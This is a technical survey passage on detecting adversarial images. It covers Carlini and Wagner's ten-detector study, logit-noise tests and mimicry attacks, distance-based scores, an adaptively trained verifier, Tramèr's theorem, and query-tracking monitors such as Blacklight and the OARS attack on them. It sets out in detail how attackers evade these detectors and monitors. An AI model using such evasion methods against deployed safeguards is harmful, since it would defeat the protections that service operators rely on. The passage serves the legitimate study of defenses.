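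Each detector relies on a property that seemed to separate normal images from altered ones. Three train a second classifier on examples of both. Three use principal components, the directions along which a set of images varies, ordered from the most variation to the least. Two compare distributions. One of these estimates how common an image's representation is among normal images, and the other is the MMD test that Grosse and colleagues ran on batches. The last two check whether the classifier's answer stays the same, one after random changes inside the network and the other after a slight blur.

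### The attack and the attacker's knowledge

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that gives an image the label the attacker wants. If x is the original image, x′ the altered one and t the wanted label, the attack minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

Zᵢ(x′) is the logit for label i, the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The first term keeps the change to the image small. The second measures how far the target label's logit is below the highest other logit. It stops falling once the target label's logit exceeds all others by κ, so a larger κ produces a more confident wrong answer. A binary search finds the constant c that balances the two terms.

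This attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so Carlini and Wagner recorded the distortion, the average L2 distance between the original and altered images. A detector can be useful by this measure even if every attack succeeds, as long as it forces the attacker to make visible changes.

The attacks assume three kinds of attacker, who differ in what they know about the defense. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector, so it can mount a white-box adaptive attack. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has to train a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality.

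The tests used two collections of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and the classifier got 99.4% of them right. It classified 91.5% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly. The table shows the results for attackers with zero and perfect knowledge.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output class for altered images | MNIST: 98.5% detected. CIFAR-10: 70% detected with 40% false positives | Always succeeds. Distortion rises 10% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
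| Second classifier that reads the image | MNIST: 98% accuracy. CIFAR-10: as above | Always succeeds. Distortion rises 13% on MNIST, under 5% on CIFAR-10 |
| Second classifier that reads an inner layer | CIFAR-10: 81% detected with 28% false positives | Succeeds. Distortion rises 34% |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST |
| Classifier limited to the first principal components | – | MNIST: easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
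| Principal components of inner layers | MNIST: 62% detected with 37% false positives. CIFAR-10: 56% with 40% | No adaptive attack needed |
| MMD test on batches | Misses 100 altered MNIST images and 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | No adaptive attack needed |
| Density in a representation | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST. Distortion rises 86% |
| Random changes inside the network | 75% detected on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 98% succeed. Distortion rises 80% on MNIST, about fivefold on CIFAR-10 |
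| Blurring | Stops 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no extra distortion |

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse than expected even when the attacker did not try to evade them. Many of the original results came from tests against weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The classifier that reads an inner layer detected 99% of images altered with FGSM and another simple method. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train had to flag 28% of normal images to catch 81% of altered ones. On a service with a million inputs a day, that would mean about 280,000 false alarms daily.

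### Adding the detector's score to the attack

A second classifier is also a neural network, so an attacker who has its parameters can follow its gradients. To attack the version that reads the image, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one network with an extra label for altered images. If Z_F(x) holds the classifier's logits and Z_D(x) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image, the extra label gets the score

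(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

When the detector flags the image, the extra label's score exceeds all the ordinary logits (assuming the largest of them is positive), so the merged network outputs the extra label. Otherwise, it outputs an ordinary label. The attacker can then run the usual attack on the merged network with an ordinary label as the target, and any image that gets that label fools both the classifier and the detector.

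The detector based on the principal components of the image failed for a different reason. It relied on a quirk of how the MNIST dataset was prepared. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that altered images differ from normal ones mainly along the last components, where normal images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the pixels at the border. These pixels are nearly always zero because the digits sit in the middle of the picture. The last components consist largely of border pixels, which the attack had changed slightly. An attacker can avoid this on MNIST by leaving the border alone. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the whole frame, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference there.

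Kernel density estimation, the method in the density detector, compares a new image's representation with those of the training images that have the same label:

KDE(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) Σ_{s∈Xₜ} exp(−‖r(x) − r(s)‖² / σ²).

Here r(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, Xₜ is the set of training images with label t, and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The published formula omits the minus sign. The detector flags images whose density is below a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the detector cannot work against the standard attack, because 80% of the altered images had a higher density than their originals.

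On MNIST the detector did catch the standard attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the objective:

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KDE(x′) − m, 0).

The attacker sets m to the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty then disappears only when the altered image has a higher density than half the training images, so the attacker aims well inside the normal range. The attacker first runs the ordinary attack, then adjusts the resulting image until the detector accepts it. The distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough that people begin to notice something is wrong with the digits.

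The same idea works for any detector whose score has a useful gradient. The attacker minimises the loss for the target label plus a weighted detector score. Researchers now often include such an attack when they propose a detector, as Zhou and colleagues did with USAD. *GeoDetect* (2026), which studies models that process images and text together, describes a similar attack in which the attacker knows the detector's distance score but computes it on a different reference sample.

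Choosing the formula badly can make a detector look much safer than it is. The detector that uses random changes was the best of the ten. It relies on dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in the network, and runs each image through the network 30 times. If F_r(x) is the vector of probabilities on run r and L the number of runs, it computes

U(x) = (1/L) Σ_r ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σ_r F_r(x)‖².

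U is the variance of the answers across runs, which is zero if all the runs agree. Carlini and Wagner first used the merged-network method, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the problem to U's dependence on probabilities rather than logits. Probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single value of the weight c balances the terms of the attack's objective. They then sampled several copies of the network, each with its own fixed pattern of dropout, and searched for a change that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, although the first result alone could have led them to report that the detector resists adaptive attacks.

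Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". On CIFAR-10, the attacker needed about five times as much distortion, but people still could not see the changes.

### A test that adds noise to the image

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, proposed a test that also uses randomness, but adds it to the image. They observed that an adversarial change is finely tuned to one image, so random noise partly undoes it and the logits move back towards the true label. Noise has no such consistent effect on a normal image.

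Suppose an attacker has altered a picture of a dog so that the classifier labels it a cat. The dog logit is 6 below the cat logit. Adding noise to the picture narrows this gap to 2 on average, a change of 4. The test compares that change with a baseline from normal pictures that the classifier labels as cats. If noise narrows the gap between their dog and cat logits by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the altered picture scores (4 − 0.5)/1 = 3.5. The test repeats the calculation for every other label, flags the picture if any score exceeds its threshold, and offers that label as the correction.

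The published detection rate on CIFAR-10 was 99% with 1% false positives. Roth and colleagues also gave conditions under which the test is guaranteed to detect an attack, but an attacker can look for images that don't meet them.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, did so with a method they called the logit mimicry attack. For each label t, they averaged the logits of normal images that the classifier gives that label, once without noise (h_t) and once with noise (h′_t). They then looked for an altered image x′ that minimises

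0.25 · ‖f(x′) − h_t‖₂ + 0.75 · ‖f(x′ + δ) − h′_t‖₂,

where f gives the logits and δ is random noise. The first term makes the altered image look like a normal member of the wrong class. The second makes it react to noise as such an image would. No pixel could change by more than 8/255.

Hosseini and colleagues also built stronger detectors. One was a small neural network trained to separate normal from altered images using their logits with and without noise. They then trained this kind of network on mimicry images, and finally trained it for 25 rounds, each on 1,000 new images that could evade the current version. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate and one noise setting.

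| Detector | Standard attack | Mimicry attack | Mimicry attack that also targets the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 99.9% | 2.2% | – |
| Small neural network | 100% | 1.6% | – |
| Same network, trained on mimicry images | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Same network after 25 rounds of training | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5% of attacks at this false-positive rate, so every result against the last attack is worse than chance. Training on mimicry images gave the network a pattern to detect, but an attacker who added the network's score to the attack objective could remove that pattern too.

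The 2019 exchange also shows how much an evaluation depends on who designs the attack. Roth and colleagues had briefly considered an attacker who knows about the test and makes the change work under noise too. When Hosseini and colleagues tried this simpler attack with the same setting, the original test still caught 48.8% of the images and the small neural network caught 93.5%. The attack is designed to withstand noise, but the detector compares whole patterns of logits, and those still differed.

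Attackers also found better ways to fool a classifier and evade its detector at the same time. A step that helps fool the classifier can make the input easier to detect, and an attack that combines the two aims with a fixed weight can get stuck. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) introduces an attack that works on one aim at a time and removes the part of each step that points along the other aim's gradient. The attack reduced the accuracy of four recent defences to 0% with a detection rate of 0%.

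### Confidence, energy and distance scores

Several common detectors need no training on attacks. These are the most similar to ordinary input monitoring, because an operator can compute their thresholds from normal inputs alone.

The confidence score is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any label, and a low value raises an alarm. The energy score uses all the logits:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(Zᵢ(x)).

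If the logits are 10, 2 and 1, the energy is about −10. If they are 2, 2 and 1, it is about −2.9. High energy means that no label has a large logit, so the detector raises an alarm. Both scores take little extra computation because the classifier has already computed the logits. But an attack that pushes one logit very high makes the input look more normal on both.

The Mahalanobis score applies the distance from the first section to representations and measures it separately for each class. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes the method. For every class c, the operator averages the representations of its training images to get μ_c, and computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The score of a new image in one layer is

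M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ],

where f(x) is now its representation in that layer. This is minus the squared distance to the nearest class. A score near zero means that the image looks like a typical member of some class, and a very negative score means that it resembles none of them.

The full method also shifts the image slightly in the direction that improves its score, repeats the calculation for several layers, and weights the layers using logistic regression. Σ often has no inverse, because some combinations of values never vary in the training data. *Igeood* (2022), a paper on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, notes that a pseudo-inverse is used instead. A diagonal version needs less computation because it ignores how the values vary together and divides each squared difference by that value's own variance.

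Like the density detector, the Mahalanobis score measures only how close a representation is to normal ones, so an attacker with the parameters can move the representation closer to them. In *Learning to Verify* (November 2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how often this works. They attacked confidence, energy, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on the network's inner activations, including the detector's own score in each attack. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They kept 1,000 successful attacks per test and repeated the experiments with three random starts.

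On CIFAR-10, the bypass rates were 99.4% for the confidence detector, 99.3% for energy, 100% for Mahalanobis and 98% for activation. On two other image collections, all four rates were at least 97%.

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.55%, compared with 50% for guessing. This means that in more than 99% of random pairs of one altered and one real image, the detector rated the altered image as more normal. An operator might respond by also flagging images that look too normal, but the attacker could then aim for an average score, much as Carlini and Wagner did when they targeted the median density.

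### A verifier trained on adaptive attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector is a second network, which they call a verifier. It starts as a copy of the classifier, and training then changes the verifier while the classifier stays fixed. For each training image with true label y, they pick a wrong label r and search within the budget for an altered image u that minimises

ℓ(f(u), r) − ℓ(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r).

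Here f is the classifier, g the verifier, and ℓ a loss that is small when a network gives the stated label a high probability. The first term makes the classifier choose the wrong label, and the second makes the verifier miss the true one. G measures how far the inner activations are from those typical of class r, so the last term keeps the altered image's activations close to those of a normal member of that class. The verifier then learns to give u its true label, and the search is repeated with the updated verifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) earlier described this kind of training as a game in which the attacker changes the image to raise the loss and the defender changes the detector's parameters to lower it.

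After deployment, the classifier labels an input and the verifier gives its own probability for that label. The anomaly score is 1 minus this probability. Each label has a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of scores for normal images with that label. The table shows how often successful attacks bypassed the verifier. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles.

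| Attack on the verifier | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity limit 8/255 (used in training) | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Stronger variant of PGD, same limit | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, L2 limit 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

This is a real improvement on bypass rates of 97% or more, and it carried over to a stronger L-infinity attack that the verifier had not encountered in training. Adaptive training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate was 53.8% for the full verifier and 99.8% without adaptive training. Removing the disguise term lowered the bypass rate under PGD from 57.2% to 51.1%, so the term did not help detection, but it did help the verifier label more normal images correctly.

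The L2 result seems to show that protection against one kind of change does not extend to another, but a larger budget may explain part of the L2 attack's success on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, while the L2 attack could go up to 3.0. The STL-10 result fits this explanation if the researchers kept the pictures at their original 96 by 96 pixels. Changing all 27,648 values by 8/255 would then give an L2 distance of about 5.2, making the limit of 3.0 comparatively strict, and the L2 attack was less successful there. A test with matched budgets would show how much the choice of norm matters.

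Even within the L-infinity limit, few operators could use the verifier as their only alarm. At a 1% false positive rate, it would detect 21.5% of the PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. An operator who received a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, would get about 22 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

A month earlier, in *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) had studied what happens to a detector when the operator replaces the classifier. A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers depends on that classifier. When they moved one to a new classifier without adapting it, its average AUROC under adaptive attack was 0.299, so it usually ranked altered images as more normal than unaltered ones. Translating the new network's representations raised the average to 0.877, slightly above the 0.840 for detectors trained from scratch. The adapted detector has to run both the old and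 new networks on every input.

The figure of 0.877 probably overstates the detector's strength, although it looks much better than the verifier's figures. At a fixed threshold, the detector's accuracy was only 70.8%. Carlini and Wagner had warned against reporting accuracy alone, because a useful detector with no false positives and a useless one with many can have the same accuracy. They recommended reporting the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate.

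The attacks in *GraphRectify* may also have been too weak. The detector's AUROC was 0.836 against single-step FGSM and 0.912 against a 100-step attack with the same budget, although a longer search should be able to do at least as well as a short one. All the attacks gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, so the longer ones may have improved mainly at fooling the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list stronger adaptive attacks as future work.

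### Why a good detector would imply a good classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is closely linked to recovering its true label, even though detection seems easier. The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. Such a system is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each image within ε of x. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a system that rejects everything is not robust.

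From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. It takes the image x̂ that it receives and proceeds as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x̂, return the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at distance ε. To prove this, let x be such an image with true label y, and let the attacker send any x̂ within ε/2 of x.

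Suppose first that the detector accepts x̂. Any accepted image within ε of x must have the label y, and x̂ is within ε of x, so the classifier returns y.

Now suppose that the detector rejects x̂. The search cannot come back empty, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

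So x′ is also within ε of x. The detector accepts x′, so its label must be y, and the classifier again returns y. The new classifier therefore fails on at most the same share of images as the detector.

The same argument shows that an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε/2 of it.

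With ε = 8/255, an attacker targeting the classifier may change each pixel value by up to four brightness steps. Suppose the original image shows a truck and the detector rejects the altered version. The classifier then searches all images within four steps of the altered one for an image the detector accepts. Any such image is at most eight steps from the original, and within that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier answers "truck".

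A claim that a detector is right on 90% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 therefore implies that some classifier is right on 90% at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of that was trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255.

Tramèr used this as a plausibility check on 14 published detectors. When a paper gave only the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error, Tramèr subtracted all three from 100% to get a cautious estimate of the claimed accuracy. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For the Mahalanobis detector, the claimed accuracy was at least 81% at 20/255, while the best classifier reached 59% at 10/255. Most of the original papers had tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as holding for every attack.

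A claim can pass the check and still be false. The logit-noise test was one of the two that passed, but Hosseini and colleagues had already broken it. Its implied accuracy was 66% at 8/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier at 4/255.

The theorem does not rule out good detectors, because the search in step 2 is too slow to run. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and each can be set to nine whole brightness levels within four steps of the original. That gives 9^3,072 candidates, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A gradient search would be faster, but it might miss the accepted images. If slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones, a fast and robust detector could exist even though nobody can build an equally robust fast classifier.

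Tramèr doubts this but has not proved it. Available evidence suggests robustness depends more on the amount of training data than on computing power. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples resist every attack on their training images but fail on new ones, and more computation would not obviously fix that. The search also uses its computing power only at inference, and it needs no more training data than the detector did.

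The 2026 verifier is consistent with this explanation. It is trained to give altered images their true labels, so it is a classifier trained to resist attacks, and it flags an input when its label disagrees with the original classifier's. Hosseini and colleagues' detector, which failed despite 25 rounds of adaptive training, used only the logits of a classifier that had not been trained to resist attacks. This suggests that the verifier's gains come from better classification, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

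The theorem applies only when the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels that the attacker covers, does not obey it. The theorem also applies only to decisions about single inputs, not to monitors that examine a user's whole series of requests.

### Whether detectors raise the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that few real attackers have the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. An imperfect detector might still be worthwhile if it made attacks harder for those who don't have both.

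Carlini and Wagner's tests of attackers with limited knowledge give this reply little support. In their MNIST test of the detector that adds an extra output class, the attacker and the defender each trained a network on half of the data. The attacker prepared images on one network and sent them to the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time both with and without the detector, and the detector raised the distortion by only 4%, from 5.1 to 5.3.

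Other detectors did a little better. For the second classifier that reads an inner layer, 84% of the altered images that fooled the attacker's substitute also fooled the real detector. Using more confident adversarial examples raised this to 98% and increased the distortion by a further 28%, though people still could not see it. Against the density detector on MNIST, an attacker with only 5% of the training data succeeded with no more distortion than one who knew everything. Against the dropout detector on MNIST, 90% of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the real detector, and this rose to 98% with 15% more distortion.

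These attackers still knew which type of detector the defender had chosen, had similar training data, and had full access to the classifier when it was separate from the detector. An attacker who knows less may do much worse. Dropout caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attackers didn't know about it, and Kaya and colleagues' attack on batch tests became far easier to detect when they prepared the images on a different network. An operator who keeps both the model and the detector secret can expect some benefit, but loses much of it if the method leaks or attackers guess it from published literature.

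The defender also has to do extra computation on every input. Hosseini and colleagues ran the logit-noise test with 256 noisy copies of each image, which for a million inputs a day would mean 256 million extra runs of the classifier. The attacks took 50 steps. The simpler of the two attacks on that test used ten noisy copies and the clean image at each step, so one altered image takes about 550 runs, each with a gradient calculation, and 100 images take about 55,000. The verifier needs only one extra run per input, and it was the only detector tested in *Learning to Verify* that stopped a substantial share of fully informed attacks.

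Secrecy is also less useful if the service reveals which inputs it rejects. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) raises the possibility that an attacker who does not know which test the service uses could query the logit-noise detector and adjust the images until it accepts one. The attacker would not need the parameters but would have to send the service many closely related images.

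## Blacklight: watching for series of nearly identical queries

An attacker who can only query a model has to use trial and error to find a change to an image that fools it. Each trial image may look harmless on its own, but the images closely resemble one another, and a monitor that keeps a record of past queries can check for these similarities. Researchers call this stateful detection.

### Why query attacks repeat themselves

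Without the model's parameters, an attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. One common attack, NES, sends n noisy copies of the current image x and computes

g = (1/σn) Σᵢ L(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ,

where uᵢ is random noise, σ sets its strength, and L is the model's error, calculated from the probabilities that the service returns. Noise patterns that increase the error get more weight, so g points roughly in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker moves the image a small step that way and starts again. The noise has to be faint because g describes only the immediate surroundings of x.

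HopSkipJump, an attack designed for services that return only a label, starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original. It repeatedly halves the remaining gap to find the point where the label flips, and the last few images in that search are almost identical.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) write in *Blacklight* that a successful attack takes between 1,000 and 1,000,000 queries. They ran eight attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary images.

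### From image to fingerprint

Comparing a new image directly with a million earlier ones took Li and colleagues 23 minutes. Their system, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead:

1. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value, wraps the result round at 255, divides it by 50 and rounds down. This leaves six possible values per pixel, so most tiny changes disappear.
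2. It lays the values out in one long row and takes every run of 20 neighbours (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 picture yields 3,053 overlapping segments. A cryptographic hash function turns each segment into a number. Identical segments always get the same number, and segments that differ at all get unrelated ones.
3. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It compares the fingerprint with those of all earlier queries from all users. If any of them shares more than 25 hashes with the new one, Blacklight rejects the query.

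The example below uses nine pixels, segments of three, invented hashes and no salt. The second query differs from the first by three brightness steps at every pixel.

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 61, 130, 133, 208, 215, 98, 33, 41 | 15, 58, 127, 136, 211, 212, 101, 30, 44 |
| After quantising | 0 1 2 2 4 4 1 0 0 | 0 1 2 2 4 4 2 0 0 |
| Segments | 012, 122, 224, 244, 441, 410, 100 | 012, 122, 224, 244, 442, 420, 200 |
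| Hashes | 47, 91, 15, 78, 62, 33, 8 | 47, 91, 15, 78, 55, 83, 21 |
| Three largest | 91, 78, 62 | 91, 83, 78 |

Only one pixel crosses a multiple of 50, which changes three of the seven segments. The fingerprints still share two of their three hashes, so a monitor that requires more than half to match would flag the second query.

Because Blacklight keeps the largest hashes, similar images end up with mostly the same ones. If it instead picked 50 of the 3,053 hashes at random each time, even two identical images would share fewer than one hash on average.

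A rough calculation shows how much change Blacklight tolerates. If every pixel changes by d brightness steps, about d in 50 pixels cross a boundary, and a segment of 20 pixels stays the same with a probability of about (1 − d/50)²⁰. This probability is 67% for a change of one step and 29% for three. The share of unchanged segments falls below half at around 1.7 steps, so an attacker who can make progress with larger changes may avoid a match.

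### What Blacklight caught in 2022

Li and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times on three small-image collections and 500 times on ImageNet, with up to 100,000 queries per run. Without Blacklight, five of the eight attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on ImageNet. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries. When it rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded.

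Blacklight flagged more than 96% of the queries in most attacks. The exception was the Boundary attack, an older relative of HopSkipJump that approaches the original image more slowly. Blacklight took 18 to 42 queries to detect this attack and flagged only about 64% of its queries on the three smaller collections.

Each query's fingerprint takes up 1.6 kilobytes, so a million queries need about 2 gigabytes. An index maps each hash to the fingerprints that contain it, which keeps the search time nearly constant as the store grows. Checking a CIFAR-10 image took 4 to 8 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for running the classifier.

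The false-positive rate was below 0.1% on the standard test images and 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs. At the second rate, a service receiving a million queries a day would wrongly reject about 3,700 images daily. Users would get no answer for those images but would keep their accounts.

Video is harder because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Blacklight's false-positive rate was 1.74% on 587,137 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. An ordinary perceptual hash, designed to recognise edited copies of a picture, flagged 67% of the video frames. Before the test, Li and colleagues removed 33,227 frames that exactly matched others. Blacklight would presumably have flagged those too, which would raise its rate to about 7%. An operator could safely answer exact repeats from a stored result, because they give an attacker no new information.

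Operators need to clear the store from time to time, and a patient attacker could wait for each reset before continuing. With daily resets, the fastest such attack on CIFAR-10 took 1,092 days.

### OARS: using rejections to tune the attack

An attacker can infer from each rejection that the last image was too similar to an earlier one. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) present OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), an adaptive attack that uses this information. It can be added to existing query attacks, and the attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses.

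The attacker uses a binary search to find the faintest noise that the service usually accepts. They send a few copies of an image with noise of strength σ, then increase σ if the service rejects too many and reduce it otherwise. They tune the step size in the same way and replace any rejected query with a new random one.

OARS raised the success rate of NES against Blacklight from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 1,540 queries, compared with about 900 against an undefended model. On ImageNet, NES with OARS reached 100% with 10,551 queries, although three of the other attacks reached only 38% to 50%. At the prices commercial services charged, Blacklight added from less than $1 to about $18 to the cost of an attack.

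Making Blacklight stricter did not solve the problem. When Feng and colleagues counted two images as similar if 30% of their hashes matched instead of 50%, the false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because OARS switched to stronger noise. The researchers also considered hiding the rejections by returning random labels, but an attacker could notice the randomness, and an honest user who sent the same photograph twice might get a wrong answer.

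In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) confirmed that OARS badly weakens Blacklight, measuring a 78% success rate for the attack. Their detector reduced that to 4%, with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. It links each query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the shape of the resulting graph. An attack produces clusters of noisy copies joined by steps towards the boundary, and these clusters remain even when no two images are similar enough to trigger Blacklight.

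### Adding the order of the answers

In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang also examine the whole series, but they look at the model's answers as well as the images. Soft labels are the probabilities a model gives to each class. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probability of the original label tends to change steadily. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in harmless series of similar images.

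Their detector first collects groups of similar queries. It quantises more coarsely than Blacklight, dividing by 80 instead of 50, and occasionally rounds a value up at random, which makes its behaviour harder to work out from rejections. Once a group contains at least 15 queries, the detector takes the probability of the first image's label in each and applies the Ljung–Box test:

Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k).

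Here n is the number of queries, and rₖ is the correlation between each probability and the one k queries earlier. The sum runs over several values of k. If the order of the queries carries no information, all the correlations are close to zero and Q is small. The detector raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.025.

This greatly reduced false alarms about camera footage. Lee and colleagues tested 100 series of 50 successive camera stills at each of two image sizes. Blacklight flagged all 100 at CIFAR-10 size and 96 at ImageNet size, while the new detector flagged none. These are counts of whole series, so they are consistent with Blacklight's false alarm rate of 1.74% per frame. At that rate, 58% of 50-frame series would contain a false alarm if the errors were independent. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to stop flagging the footage, it caught only 53 of 100 attack series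 at CIFAR-10 size and 41 of 100 at ImageNet size.

The soft-label test might do worse on other footage. If a car drives slowly towards a camera, the model's confidence could rise from frame to frame, much as it changes during an attack.

The new detector had an average true-positive rate of 1.00 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when attack queries were mixed with ordinary images and camera stills. Its average false-positive rate was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.06 on ImageNet. The paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, but then they would have to add up to 1, and the ImageNet rates don't. If 0.06 is the share of normal queries flagged, a service with a million normal queries a day would get 60,000 false alarms a day. If it is the share of alarms that were false, the result is much better, but the figure depends on how common attacks were in the test.

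Lee and colleagues then combined OARS with HopSkipJump and the Boundary attack. They used 20 images from each collection and allowed 50,000 queries per image, while Feng and colleagues allowed 100,000. The table gives the attack success rates from both studies.

| Attack with OARS | Blacklight, tested by Feng and colleagues | Blacklight, tested by Lee and colleagues | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
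| HopSkipJump, CIFAR-10 | 82% | 0% | 0% |
| Boundary, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, ImageNet | 50% | 35% | 0% |
| Boundary, ImageNet | 38% | 55% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are weaker evidence than they look, because the attacks on CIFAR-10 also failed against Blacklight, which Feng and colleagues had beaten with the same two methods. Their successful attacks needed only 1,615 and 3,302 queries on average, so the smaller query allowance can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues' version of the attack was probably weaker or had a stricter perturbation budget. Even without a detector, their HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries, while Li and colleagues' version needed about 1,200 on CIFAR-10 and 12,400 on ImageNet.

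The ImageNet results are better evidence because the attacks did sometimes beat Blacklight there, after an average of 23,075 queries for HopSkipJump and 41,073 for Boundary. But with 20 images, even an attack with a 14% success rate would fail on all of them about one time in twenty.

Lee and colleagues argue that OARS can now succeed only by adding so much noise that it "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack", but their results show no successes at any noise level. OARS needed about twice as much noise to avoid a match as it did with Blacklight. For the Boundary attack on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation rose from 4.0 to 8.1, apparently in brightness steps. That is about the size of the 8/255 changes that researchers routinely allow, so it is weak evidence of visible damage. The noise is also in the trial images, which no person needs to look at, and only the final image has to seem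 normal. Stronger noise does hurt the attacker by making the gradient estimates less accurate, which is a more convincing explanation for the failures.

Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the similarity stage and designed no attack on the soft-label test. They acknowledge that their results do not rule out successful attacks. An attacker might weaken the soft-label test by mixing in similar images whose probabilities follow no pattern.

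### Attacks with few queries or none

Stateful detection misses transfer attacks (the substitute-model attacks described earlier) because they may need no trial queries on the target. An attacker who trains the substitute on the target's answers must query the target, but can use varied images that share few hashes.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding a second defense, training the protected model on adversarial examples from several networks. On CIFAR-10, this training stopped the one substitute attack they tried, which dates from 2017. They add that transfer is less reliable with large models or when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Some attackers therefore start with a substitute and refine the image on the target. In Blacklight's tests of two such hybrid attacks, the refinement still took more than 1,200 queries, so Blacklight caught both attacks after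 two queries.

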